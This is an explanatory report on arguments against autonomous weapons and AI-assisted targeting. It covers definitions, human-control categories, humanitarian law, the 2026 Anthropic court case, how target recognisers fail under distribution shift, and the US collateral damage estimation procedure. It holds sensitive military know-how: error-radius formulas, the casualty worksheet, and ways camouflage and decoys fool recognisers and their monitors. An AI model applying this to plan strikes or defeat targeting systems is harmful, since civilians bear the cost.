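# Arguments against fully autonomous weapons and AI-assisted targeting

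## What is the case against letting AI choose targets?

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A targeting decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or describes possible targets for people, who then decide whether to attack. Armed forces already have both. Some warships carry guns that can shoot down incoming missiles without an order for each shot. Every US combatant command uses the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that shows battlefield data on a digital map, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). In autumn 2026, US defense secretary Pete Hegseth proposed a separate Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that officials were setting deadlines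 for it by December.

Some critics hold that no machine should choose whom to kill, however well it performs. Others argue on technical grounds that AI systems are unsafe without human control because they fail in conditions unlike their training data, cannot weigh civilian harm against military gain, and can produce false statements that sound confident. Employees of two leading AI companies made this technical argument to a US court in March 2026. The strength of the argument depends on which system is used and at what stage of a strike.

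### The stages of a strike

The kill chain is the military term for the steps from finding a target to destroying it. Suppose a drone films a parked lorry. The lorry first has to be found in hours of video, and software can now mark every vehicle. Identifying it as a target is harder, because a lorry full of rockets may look the same from above as one full of flour. Analysts compare the picture with intercepted calls, informants' reports and the lorry's earlier movements, and software can match or summarise those records. Analysts also have to establish that the law permits an attack. According to a US manual on identifying and approving targets, neglecting this work can cause strategic damage (described in Aftergood, 2016, *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*).

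Planners then choose a weapon. The size of the warhead, the fuse, and the angle and time of the strike all affect who nearby might die, so planners also predict civilian deaths, injuries and damage, which is called collateral damage estimation. Software can propose the weapon and calculate the prediction. A commander approves or refuses the strike, often with a lawyer's advice, and a crew carries it out. Afterwards, analysts study new images to see what the weapon hit and decide whether another strike is needed. If they are careless, they can miss an earlier mistake about what the lorry was.

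AI can therefore be used well after the first review of the video. Human Rights Watch reports in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) that armed forces are bringing AI into decisions about whom to target, what force to use and how to weigh expected harm to civilians. The attraction is speed. US forces used AI tools to manage large amounts of data in the campaign against Iran and hit 1,000 targets within the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026).

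With a decision-support system, analysts still identify the lorry before a commander approves the attack on it. With an autonomous weapon, the commander approves the attack earlier and in more general terms, such as any rocket launcher within a given area for the next two hours. After launch, the weapon's sensors and software match a particular vehicle to that description, and no person checks the match. Much of the dispute over autonomous weapons is about this gap between what the commander approved and what the weapon hits.

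### Weapons, advice and the models inside them

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, describes how these weapons work in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025). An autonomous weapon applies force when its sensors detect something that fits a "target profile", such as the shape, speed or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. It does not need AI, so a landmine set off by a footstep counts. A weapon does not qualify merely because it steers itself or locks on to a target that a person has already picked. The chair of the United Nations expert group on these weapons, quoted in Sari (2026), applies much the same test, which is whether the weapon can find, choose and attack a target without its human operator taking part.

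Armed forces currently use autonomous weapons more narrowly than the definition allows. According to the ICRC, they generally use autonomous weapons other than mines against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and a human operator supervises almost all of these weapons. Most critics of AI targeting worry mainly about offensive weapons that search for vehicles or people in places where civilians live, not about a ship's missile defences. The ICRC (2026) sees a recent trend towards looser limits on where, and against what, forces may use autonomous weapons.

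Decision-support systems raise a different problem. Their errors kill only if a person accepts them, and in June 2026 a group of rights organisations told the court hearing the case between the AI company Anthropic and the US government that this safeguard is already failing. According to the Tech Justice Law Project's account of their brief, AI systems reduce terabytes of data to recommendations that operators "cannot meaningfully review". Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, maintains that people will always make the final decision on what to shoot, though a person may have the last word without having the time or information to use it well. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, goes further and treats the whole software-run kill chain as a weapon system in its own right.

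The type of model matters as much as its place in the chain. An image recogniser takes in pixels and typically produces a box around an object, a category such as "tank" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Its designers train it on many labelled pictures, and its operators choose the score above which a detection counts. It can miss a tank or label a tractor as one. Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that Google employees protested against in 2018, partly involved using image recognisers on aerial surveillance images.

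A language model, such as Anthropic's Claude, produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It can summarise a hundred intelligence reports, answer an officer's questions about them or propose a plan. Its characteristic error is hallucination, which means presenting a false or unsupported statement as fact. In targeting, it might invent a link between a phone number and an address, in a paragraph that otherwise reads like a competent analyst's work. Some newer models handle both pictures and text, and one targeting system may contain several models. A language model can therefore include an image recogniser's label in a summary but leave out how uncertain the label was.

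### Three degrees of human control

US policy classifies weapons by what the operator does, not by how advanced the technology is. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) sets out the categories, which come from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023.

With a "human in the loop", a person selects each target, or a specific group of targets, before the weapon engages it. The directive calls such weapons semi-autonomous. A missile that steers itself after launch is also semi-autonomous if a person chose its target.

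With a "human on the loop", the weapon selects and attacks targets while an operator watches and can stop it. The value of that veto depends on how much time the operator has. An operator with two seconds to judge an incoming missile can do little more than trust the system, but one supervising a slow drone over open ground may have minutes to decide.

When a weapon operates with a "human out of the loop", people design it, set its limits and decide to launch it, but nobody reviews the individual targets or intervenes after activation. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that writers routinely confuse this category with others, which can lead to dangerous mistakes when forces deploy the weapons.

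US policy does not prohibit out-of-the-loop weapons, though many people believe it does. It requires that a weapon's design leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" by commanders and operators when they use force. The Congressional Research Service notes that this means broad involvement in how, when, where and why forces use a weapon, not manual control of it. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, sets the American wording beside Britain's, which is "appropriate human oversight". As worded, neither phrase requires a person to approve each attack. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered that the US directive be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that.

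### What the law asks of an attacker

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies to these systems as it does to any other weapon. Three of its duties come up throughout the debate.

Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives. Civilians are protected from attack except while they take a direct part in the fighting.

The rule of proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage anticipated. Because the test depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, civilian deaths alone do not make a strike unlawful, and a strike may be unlawful even if it kills nobody.

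Precautions in attack are the steps an attacker must take to protect civilians: verifying the target, choosing means that reduce the danger where feasible, and calling off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

The ICRC stresses that these duties fall on human beings. Some precautions expressly apply to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". On this reading, machines may carry out technical tasks, but people must determine whether an attack is lawful and answer for that judgement.

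### The engineers' brief

On 9 March 2026 Anthropic sued the US government. The government had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Hours later, employees of its rivals Google and OpenAI filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic* counted 37 signatories, including Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Nolan (2026) noted in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* that they signed in a personal capacity.

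Newswav's *OpenAI and Google workers back Anthropic in legal battle with US government* quotes the signatories' central claim about weapons, that the best current AI systems "cannot safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting". They gave three technical reasons: the systems are unreliable in unfamiliar conditions, cannot make contextual tradeoffs about collateral effects, and hallucinate. The signatories know how such models fail, and they were defending a competitor, so commercial self-interest is an unlikely motive. But their opinion cannot replace measurements, and each reason needs its own evidence.

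The argument about unfamiliar conditions concerns distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained and tested on and the data it receives in use. This happens often in war because of smoke, rubble, new camouflage and civilian cars with guns bolted on. A drop in accuracy does not necessarily endanger civilians, because if the system's confidence score also drops and it holds its fire, it may miss a tank but will not kill a farmer. Critics therefore have to show that the errors harm civilians often enough to matter, and that the confidence score does not reliably warn of them. They also have to compare the system's errors with those of soldiers, who make mistakes in smoke too.

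An attack may be unlawful even if the software identifies everything correctly, for example if a school bus pulls up beside a lorry carrying rockets. Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that the machine need not weigh civilian harm against military advantage, because the commander did so before launch and confined the weapon to a place and time where few civilians would be. To rebut this, critics must show that circumstances can change between launch and impact in ways the commander could not have allowed for, and that the weapon can neither notice the change nor stop. This is much easier to show for a drone that circles a town for an hour than for a missile that flies for thirty seconds over open sea.

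A stronger version of the argument is that machines, by their nature, are unfit to make this judgement. It rests on moral philosophy or on a reading of the law like the ICRC's, so accuracy figures could not prove or disprove it.

The objection about hallucination applies to the fewest systems. A drone guided only by an image recogniser can mistake a tractor for a tank, but it does not compose false reports. Hallucination counts against a weapon only if a generative model's text affects who is killed and the false statement gets past any later checks. The objection is therefore more obviously about decision-support systems, although the signatories' conclusion was about full autonomy. It would apply directly to an autonomous weapon that used a language model to interpret orders or choose among targets.

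### "Not reliable enough" today

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had taken a similar position two weeks before the brief. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, he wrote that frontier AI systems (the most capable general-purpose models) are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" (Amodei, 2026). He added that without proper oversight such weapons could not match the critical judgement of professional troops, and that the necessary guardrails did not yet exist. The statement contains no error rates or test results, and it came from one party to a contract dispute.

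Amodei does not oppose military AI. He called the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy, conceded that even fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. He objects to fielding fully autonomous weapons now, and he explains what would remove his objection.

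An argument from reliability can lapse as models improve. Amodei wrote about AI "today" and the employees about the best systems "currently available", and both were describing the models of early 2026. Anyone who relies on their argument has to check it again as models improve, and has to say what level of performance would be enough. The US government has argued since 2018 that automated identification and engagement can make weapons more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians. If tests confirmed this for some class of weapon, reliability would become a reason to use it. That could happen sooner in some settings than others, since a system could be reliable enough to use against warships long before anyone should trust it in a city street.

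Better models will not settle the matter by themselves, though, because reliability in war depends partly on an enemy who is trying to undermine it. A model's high score on old images is weak evidence of how it will handle new decoys. The ICRC lists hacking, spoofing, deception and unforeseen interactions with other weapons among the dangers that are greater in war than in peacetime, and it concludes that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in armed conflict.

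## Why do target-recognition systems fail away from their training data?

Snow, a new camera angle or a move to another country can be enough to make a target-recognition system do worse in war than in tests, even if no enemy tries to deceive it.

An image recogniser is usually a neural network, a long series of simple calculations that depend on millions of adjustable numbers. To train one, people draw a box around each object in thousands of pictures and label it "tank", "lorry" or "person". A program runs the network on each picture, measures how far the output is from the human label, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the network gives the right label for most of those pictures.

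Training makes a model rely on any pattern in the pixels that helps predict the label, including patterns unrelated to the object. If nearly every tank in the training images stands on sand, a sandy background will raise the score for "tank", and a tank in a forest will score lower than it should. Something similar may have happened in Project Maven. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*, models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Clothing, buildings and light also differ between the two countries, so the background may not explain the whole drop.

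Before releasing a recogniser, its designers test it on labelled pictures that they kept out of the training. These pictures usually come from the same source as the training pictures. If that source is P, the test estimates the average error

R(P) = average of L(f(x), y) over examples (x, y) drawn from P,

where x is a picture, y is its true label, f(x) is the recogniser's output and L is a penalty for wrong outputs. In war the pictures come from a different source, Q, with its own places, seasons and cameras. More test pictures from P make the estimate of R(P) more precise, but R(Q) can still be far higher. A score of 95% is always a score on a particular kind of data.

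### Changes in appearance, base rate and meaning

A distribution shift is any difference between P and Q. The most familiar kind is covariate shift, in which objects look different but the right label for any given picture stays the same (P(x) ≠ Q(x), while P(y | x) = Q(y | x)). For example, a tank covered in snow should still be labeled a tank. Changes of season, sensor and terrain all cause covariate shift, and so does damage. Maven's algorithms struggled in Ukraine with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets, according to the review of Manson's book. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of recognition in radar images, lists changes in a target's pose, background noise and electronic jamming among the conditions that a system must withstand.

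The base rate is the share of objects or people in a system's view that are lawful targets. It can differ between training and deployment (P(y) ≠ Q(y)) even when each kind of object looks the same in both (P(x | y) = Q(x | y)). Suppose engineers tune a detector on footage of an armoured column in open country, and a commander then uses it over a town. The tanks and vans look the same as before, and the detector distinguishes them equally well. But there are now a hundred vans for every tank, so far more of its alarms are false.

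A change of meaning, or concept shift, occurs when the same picture calls for a different label: P(y | x) ≠ Q(y | x), even if P(x) = Q(x). For example, fighters might start using a type of pickup truck that only farmers drove until last month. A sharper camera would not solve the problem, because the two groups' trucks may look identical, and the law still protects the farmers' trucks. The correct label for a building can change too. The school at Minab in Iran, which a Tomahawk missile hit in 2026, had been inside a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall separated it from the compound between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026).

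An enemy can cause all of these shifts deliberately. Camouflage changes a vehicle's appearance. Decoys resemble the targets in the training pictures, so a smaller share of the objects that look like rocket launchers really are launchers. Fighters who switch to civilian vehicles make a vehicle's appearance a less reliable sign of who is using it, and endanger the civilians who drive similar ones. Snow exposes a recogniser's weaknesses only by chance, but an enemy who discovers a weakness can exploit it every time. An error rate averaged over ordinary conditions may therefore badly understate the error rate in combat.

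### How a good detector produces mostly false alarms

The effect of the base rate is easy to calculate. If b is the share of vehicles that are military, d is the share of military vehicles that the detector flags, and f is the share of civilian vehicles that it wrongly flags, then

P(military | alarm) = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f).

Take a detector that catches 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of civilian ones, and suppose it scans 10,000 vehicles.

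| Setting | Military vehicles flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the vehicles are military | 4,750 of 5,000 | 100 of 5,000 | 98% |
| 1 vehicle in 100 is military | 95 of 100 | 198 of 9,900 | 32% |
| 1 in 100 is military, and field conditions cut detection to 80% and raise false alarms to 6% | 80 of 100 | 594 of 9,900 | 12% |

When the share of military vehicles falls from half to one in a hundred, two in three alarms are false. The detector is as good as before, but there are many more civilian vehicles for it to misidentify. In poor field conditions, it flags more than seven civilian vehicles for every military one and misses 20 of the 100 military vehicles.

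It would be hard to make up the difference through better engineering alone. Where only one vehicle in a hundred is military, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.02%, or one civilian vehicle in 5,000, for 98% of alarms to be correct.

A change of base rate also makes confidence scores misleading. Suppose a score of 0.9 was accurate when half the vehicles were military, so that it meant odds of 9 to 1. If only one vehicle in a hundred is military, the starting odds fall from even to 1 to 99, and the same picture gives odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%. Engineers can easily correct for this if they know the new base rate. In a war they seldom will, because the share of military vehicles may vary between neighbouring streets and with the time of day.

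The harm from false alarms depends on what happens after the system flags a vehicle. Even in the table's worst case, a decision-support system could help analysts by narrowing 10,000 vehicles to 674 that deserve a closer look. An autonomous weapon that attacked all 674 would mostly hit civilians.

### The Air Force test and Project Maven

The best-known military example is a US Air Force test that Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence official, described in 2021. Defense One reported it in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The Air Force first gave an experimental recogniser slanting views of one surface-to-surface missile, all from the same sensor. It then gave the recogniser data from another sensor, which was used to look for several missiles from almost directly above. The recogniser was right about 25% of the time but rated its confidence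 at about 90%. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

The article gives only round figures and no sample size. The test also changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles at once, so it cannot show which change caused the failure. But all three changes are routine in military operations.

Such gaps are also hard to close, according to the article. An air force may have plenty of overhead pictures but very few from other angles, and it cannot easily photograph Chinese or Russian missiles on demand. A company that builds self-driving cars, by contrast, can send out more cars to film pedestrians from new angles.

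In 2024, Bloomberg reported that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, against about 60% for Project Maven's algorithm. The algorithm's accuracy fell to about 30% in snow, according to the Kyiv Independent's account. That account does not include soldiers' accuracy in snow, which is presumably also lower, so it is unclear whether snow widens the gap between soldiers and the algorithm. Maven has since spread well beyond where it began. The Wire China interviewed Manson about its path from the deserts of the war on terror to the South China Sea.

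Recognisers have improved since the Air Force and Maven results, but they have not necessarily become less sensitive to distribution shift. Public research offers better evidence on this than officials' remarks do.

### Satellite pictures across years and regions

*WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for distribution shift, includes a task in which a model assigns each satellite picture to one of 62 categories of building or land use. Researchers trained a model on 76,863 pictures from 2002 to 2013, then tested it on pictures of new locations from the same years and from 2016 to 2018.

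The model was right 59.7% of the time on pictures from the same years as its training data, 53.0% on later ones, and 48.1% on those from 2017 alone. The drop was much larger in Africa, where accuracy fell from 69.1% to 32.3%, although African pictures from the earlier period had been among the easiest. A shortage of African training pictures cannot fully explain this, because Oceania also had few and accuracy there held up much better. *WILDS* suggests that Africa may have changed more over those years, and that a different mix of buildings, with more single homes and fewer recreational facilities, may account for part of the drop. Accuracy declined gradually, with no sudden fall when a new satellite sensor came into use in 2014, and a gradual decline is harder for an operator to notice.

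More recent models also lose accuracy in unfamiliar settings. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) cites EarthShift, a benchmark that tests how eight large models, trained mostly on satellite or aerial pictures, perform on unfamiliar regions, sensors and periods. Their performance fell by roughly 15 to 20%, and they held up no better than models with general training on everyday photographs.

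*Accuracy on the Line* (2021), whose tests included the same satellite pictures as *WILDS*, however, found a strong correlation between a model's accuracy on familiar data and its accuracy under shift. Progress on ordinary benchmarks therefore tends to carry over to new conditions. But accuracy can still drop sharply in those conditions, since the correlation would be just as strong if every model lost 20 points.

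### Detection from the air

Satellite benchmarks test whether a model can classify a whole image, but a targeting system must also find small objects within it. Researchers judge object detectors by recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision, the share of its detections that are right. Average precision (AP) combines the two across all confidence thresholds into a score from 0 to 100, which is not the percentage of correct answers.

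In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) trained four detectors to find cars in aerial pictures of New Zealand and tested them on pictures of Utah. The detectors' average precision (AP) was between 53 and 63. Both places were at peace, and the pictures had the same resolution. Detectors that search for whatever a user describes in words scored only 9 to 18, so broad training did not make up for a lack of training on aerial pictures.

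Performance drops more the further the new setting is from the old one. Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, trained a detector on infrared drone footage from three collections. It scored 63.3 on new pictures from those collections and 50.8 on a fourth collection with a similar viewpoint. On a fifth, filmed from 5 to 20 metres up instead of mostly 40 to 120, it scored 25.6.

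Some of that difference arose because the low-altitude pictures were inherently harder. To separate this difficulty from the effect of unfamiliarity, Eker and colleagues added real infrared training pictures from each new setting. The scores rose to 67.5 and 52.3, so unfamiliarity had lowered them by about 17 points for the similar collection and 27 for the very different one.

Unlike these studies, which used civilian scenes, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) used military ones in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*. Researchers from European defence companies and institutes filmed tanks, armoured vehicles, cars and people at a French military site and in snow near Kongsberg, Norway. They ran publicly available detectors on the footage, and the best scored an average precision (AP) of 29.3. Extra training on drone footage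 of Chinese cities raised one model's score on aerial images from 17.5 to 27.1, but lowered a larger version's score on images taken from the ground from 29.7 to 21.9.

These scores don't measure the accuracy of fielded weapons. The detectors had no special training on military footage, and the scoring could penalise a box drawn around a tank if it left out the gun barrel. But the test was too easy in one respect, because it put tanks and family cars into a single "vehicle" class, and a targeting system has to tell them apart.

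Bad weather can make a detector miss more objects and also get a larger share of its detections wrong. Many detection studies report a combined score that does not separate these errors, but Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Distribution Shift*, measured both on simulated drone pictures of a city. They trained a detector in clear weather and tested it in three mixtures of rain, snow, fog, dust and falling leaves. Precision, the share of detections that were correct, fell from 0.75 in clear weather to 0.35, 0.16 and 0.50 in the mixtures. Recall, the share of objects detected, fell from 0.62 to between 0.14 and 0.35. The detections covered vegetation and construction as well as vehicles and pedestrians, so these figures do not directly show how many civilian vehicles would be attacked.

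Missed objects can be dangerous too. In *AegisBench* (2026), two high-school students, Vinaykumar and Kamasani, tested three detectors that search-and-rescue teams might use to find people from drones. On one of the two datasets, rain reduced the detectors' recall by at most 11%. When the students darkened the pictures to about 4.5% of the original light, comparable to a dim dusk, no detector found anyone. On 300 real night pictures, the detectors found 2 of 759 people. The pictures came from ordinary cameras, and darkness would affect thermal cameras less.

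Vinaykumar and Kamasani point out that this failure produces no warning, because a picture full of undetected people gives the same output as an empty one. If a weapon uses a detector to find targets, it does not attack the people the detector misses. But if it used the same detector to check that no civilians were near a target, every missed person would make the strike seem safer than it was.

Not every detector fails badly in unfamiliar settings. *SULAND v2* (2026) tested detectors of surface landmines in such settings, and although all of them lost accuracy, the one that held up best fell only from 0.880 to 0.799 on a scale of 0 to 1. A detector's design seemed to matter more than its size. Commanders therefore cannot lower every test score by the same amount to predict accuracy in the field, and the loss has to be measured for each system in each new setting.

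### Confidence under shift

Holding fire when confidence is low protects civilians only if the confidence scores can be trusted. A recogniser is well calibrated if it is right about 90% of the time when its score is 0.9, about 60% of the time when its score is 0.6, and so on. To measure this, researchers sort predictions into bins by score and compute the expected calibration error:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|.

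Zero is perfect. In the Air Force test, the gap between confidence and accuracy was about 0.65.

Lehmann and colleagues examined calibration in 16 models that classify satellite and aerial images. On clear images, the models averaged an accuracy of 0.84, typically with a calibration error of about 0.04. The researchers then added artificial cloud in five grades. At the third grade, accuracy fell to 0.34 and calibration error exceeded 0.2 for all but one model. At the fifth, accuracy was 0.15 and calibration errors ranged from 0.32 to 0.82. Almost every model became overconfident. Calibration on clear images also did little to predict which models would be best calibrated under cloud. The rank correlation at the third grade was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

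They also tried the usual fixes. Temperature scaling divides a model's raw scores by a number chosen to make its confidence match its accuracy on clear pictures. Among models pretrained on satellite or aerial pictures, the average error under grade-3 cloud was 0.403 with temperature scaling and 0.400 without it. Averaging several separately trained classifiers helped somewhat. A classifier built to express more uncertainty roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear pictures.

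In the test that matters most for weapons, Lehmann and colleagues discarded the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence scores, much as a weapon might hold fire when its score is low. This made the remaining predictions more accurate on clear pictures, but the benefit shrank to nothing as the pictures got worse, because many wrong predictions had high scores.

The heaviest cloud covered the whole picture, and a human analyst might have done no better, but would have known that only cloud was visible. The study used land-use categories and artificial cloud, and it trained only a small final layer on top of each model, so full retraining might give different results. The findings still undermine the assumption that a high threshold will keep a weapon safe in conditions its designers did not foresee.

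### Fresh data and frequent retraining

The most reliable remedy is to train on pictures from the place where the system will operate. Eker and colleagues raised their detector's score on the low-altitude footage from 25.6 to 52.3 with only about a thousand labelled pictures from that setting, without reducing its performance on the original collections. *WILDS* reports that replacing half of the older satellite pictures with newer ones, while keeping the total the same, raised accuracy in the worst region from 32.3% to 48.6%. Three training methods intended to make models robust without newer pictures gave no improvement.

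Combat footage from Ukraine is so valuable because it shows real vehicles in mud and snow, under camouflage and after damage. Lieutenant General Christopher Donahue, who commanded the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, said of the war that "this became our laboratory", according to the Kyiv Independent. Labelling the footage takes a great deal of work, though. The review of Manson's book says a single algorithm needs perhaps 10,000 accurately labelled images.

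Ukrainian data would probably help most in another war against similar equipment on similar terrain, and would help less in the Philippines. Footage from a front line where most vehicles are military is also a poor guide to the mix of traffic in a city. At the start of a new war there may be no relevant footage, and an enemy who changes camouflage or decoys can make last month's training out of date.

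Retraining helps least when an object looks the same but its meaning has changed. A model can't learn from thousands of new pictures of a pickup truck that fighters now drive it. Someone must find that out by other means and label the pictures correctly. If the labels come from earlier targeting decisions, retraining may build earlier mistakes into the new model.

Synthetic images can fill some of the gaps in training data. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) notes that existing drone-detection datasets often lack adverse weather and some seasons, and it proposes adding synthetic images of those conditions. Fang and colleagues generated synthetic images of Utah, guided by real ones labeled only for whether a vehicle was present, and raised their detectors' scores to between 69 and 75.

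Synthetic training images help only as far as their makers have correctly guessed what the real setting looks like. Eker and colleagues recovered part of the loss by converting ordinary colour images into artificial infrared ones, but their best result on the low-altitude footage was 41.6, compared with 52.3 using real infrared. One of their image generators shifted the vehicles slightly, so the labels no longer matched, and the detector performed worse than it had without the extra images. In the search-and-rescue tests, training on mild artificial darkness helped with deeper artificial darkness but not with real night.

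### Refusing unfamiliar inputs and restricting use

Another remedy is to detect pictures the recogniser cannot handle. Because the recogniser's confidence is a poor guide, researchers look at the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. If the activations for a new picture lie far from those for the training pictures, a separate program flags the picture as unfamiliar. Lehmann and colleagues consider this approach more promising than relying on confidence, though they did not test whether it restores calibration. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) applies the idea to self-driving cars, using large general-purpose vision models to detect both changed conditions and new kinds of object.

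Simple rules can also catch some errors. Ngu and colleagues added a system that learned rules for rejecting implausible detections, such as a pedestrian who overlaps with a vehicle. In one weather mixture, the clear-weather detector's precision rose from 0.35 to 0.62, while its recall fell only from 0.27 to 0.25. That is a good trade-off for a weapon, because false detections may lead it to attack the wrong thing. But more than a third of the remaining detections were wrong.

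These monitors detect unfamiliar appearance. When the base rate changes, each vehicle still looks as it did in training, so a single picture contains nothing to flag. The same is true of a farmer's truck that resembles a fighter's, and a good decoy is designed to look familiar. An enemy could also make ordinary targets look strange so that the monitor keeps the weapon from firing. Commanders would then be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive or turn it off.

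Armed forces can instead limit where they use a system and what it may attack. Luke Cropsey of the US Air Force argues that, in narrow uses, operators can keep "a fairly good intuition" for what the results should look like, so they can check them (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*). Researchers are also developing ways to measure how unfamiliar a new place is. *OT on the Map* (2026) compares satellite pictures from 25 countries or regions, and planners could make a similar comparison before sending a system somewhere new. The Ukrainian drone companies that spoke to Military Times all limit the machine's role by leaving the final decision to strike to a human operator.

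Restricting where a weapon operates can improve its accuracy more than years of work on the detector. In the worst case in the table, where field conditions cut detection to 80% and raised false alarms to 6%, only 12% of alarms were correct. If the commander confined the same detector to an area where half the vehicles were military, 93% of its alarms would be correct. This helps explain why armed forces have so far kept most autonomous weapons to such narrow uses.

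The protection lasts only while the area stays as the commander expected. If refugees drive into it after launch and military vehicles again make up one in a hundred vehicles there, the share of alarms that are correct falls from 93% back to 12%, and the detector's output may not show the change.

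## How is expected civilian harm estimated before a strike?

Even after analysts have identified a target correctly, the commander needs to know how many civilians an attack on it is likely to hurt. US forces have a written procedure for predicting this, and at its core is a simple sum:

expected casualties = sum over places of (people present × chance that each is hurt).

Engineers can test how the warhead, its accuracy and the surrounding walls affect a person's chance of being hurt. The number of people present is much harder to find out because it depends on where civilians go during a war.

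The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), a manual for US commands, sets out the procedure in detail. A July 2024 edition replaced it, but the Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) shows that the course still teaches five levels of analysis and a casualty worksheet. Military schools in Canada, France, Australia and the Netherlands teach the same course.

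### No-strike lists and hazard circles

Estimating civilian harm begins long before any particular strike. Each regional command keeps a no-strike list, a database that records the location and use of each protected place. The most sensitive category includes hospitals, schools, places of worship, refugee camps and dams. A second category includes homes, markets and power stations.

A place such as a school can lose its protection if, for example, fighters store weapons there. Analysts then add a second, "hostile" code to its record. If the school shows no sign of returning to civilian use within 12 months, commands should have the civilian entry removed, according to the manual. Analysts are supposed to keep the removed entry under review, but if pupils come back unnoticed after that, the database will show only a military target.

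For each strike, an analyst first confirms that others have positively identified the target and outlines it on an image that should be less than 90 days old. The 90-day rule doesn't apply to the database, so the analyst may be using a recent image with an old database label.

At level 1, the analyst draws a circle around the target wide enough to cover the effects of almost any non-nuclear weapon in the US inventory. If the circle contains no protected place, the estimate is "low" and the procedure puts no restrictions on the weapon. Otherwise the analyst tries smaller circles, first for precision-guided weapons in general (level 2) and then for a particular warhead and fuse (level 3). A person standing in the open outside these circles should have less than a 10% chance of a serious wound.

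At level 4, a guided bomb has to explode underground or inside the target building, which absorbs most of the fragments. The main remaining danger is that the blast collapses a neighbouring building onto the people inside. The circle therefore marks the distance beyond which the blast should do almost no structural damage.

Each radius also allows for misses. Engineers combine the distance from the aim point within which 90% of weapons land (CE90) with the distance within which the target's true position lies 90% of the time (TLE90):

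TE90 = √(CE90² + TLE90²).

If the target location error and the weapon's delivery error are both 6 metres, the combined error is about 8.5 metres. Planners then add the warhead's damage radius. They can reduce the danger to civilians by moving the aim point, changing the direction of attack or using another structure as a shield.

### The casualty worksheet

If civilian buildings still lie inside the level 4 circle, the analyst moves to level 5 and estimates casualties. A dual-use target, such as a power station that serves both an army and a town, always gets a level 5 estimate. The worksheet applies this formula to each affected place:

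casualties = (affected floor area in square feet / 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor.

Analysts estimate how many people are in a building from a regional table that covers more than 20 kinds of building, with separate figures for day, night and special events such as religious holidays. If they have better information about a particular building, they use that instead.

The casualty factor is 1.0 for people outdoors and for buildings that extend into the inner half of the circle, and 0.25 for buildings that reach only the outer half. The weapon's engineering therefore affects the estimate only through the size of the circle and the choice between these two values. The analyst adds up the estimated casualties for the buildings, includes any civilians the enemy is known to be using as involuntary human shields, and rounds up the total.

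In this invented example, a bomb aimed at a weapons store would affect a quarter of the building next door. That building has 10,000 square feet of floor, so the affected area is 2,500 square feet, all of it within the outer half of the circle. The densities in the table are also invented.

| The building next door | People per 1,000 sq ft | Calculation | Estimated casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse, by day | 1 | 2.5 × 1 × 0.25 = 0.6 | 1 |
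| School, by day | 30 | 2.5 × 30 × 0.25 = 18.75 | 19 |
| School, by night | 0 | 2.5 × 0 × 0.25 = 0 | 0 |
| School sheltering displaced families, by night | 40 | 2.5 × 40 × 0.25 = 25 | 25 |

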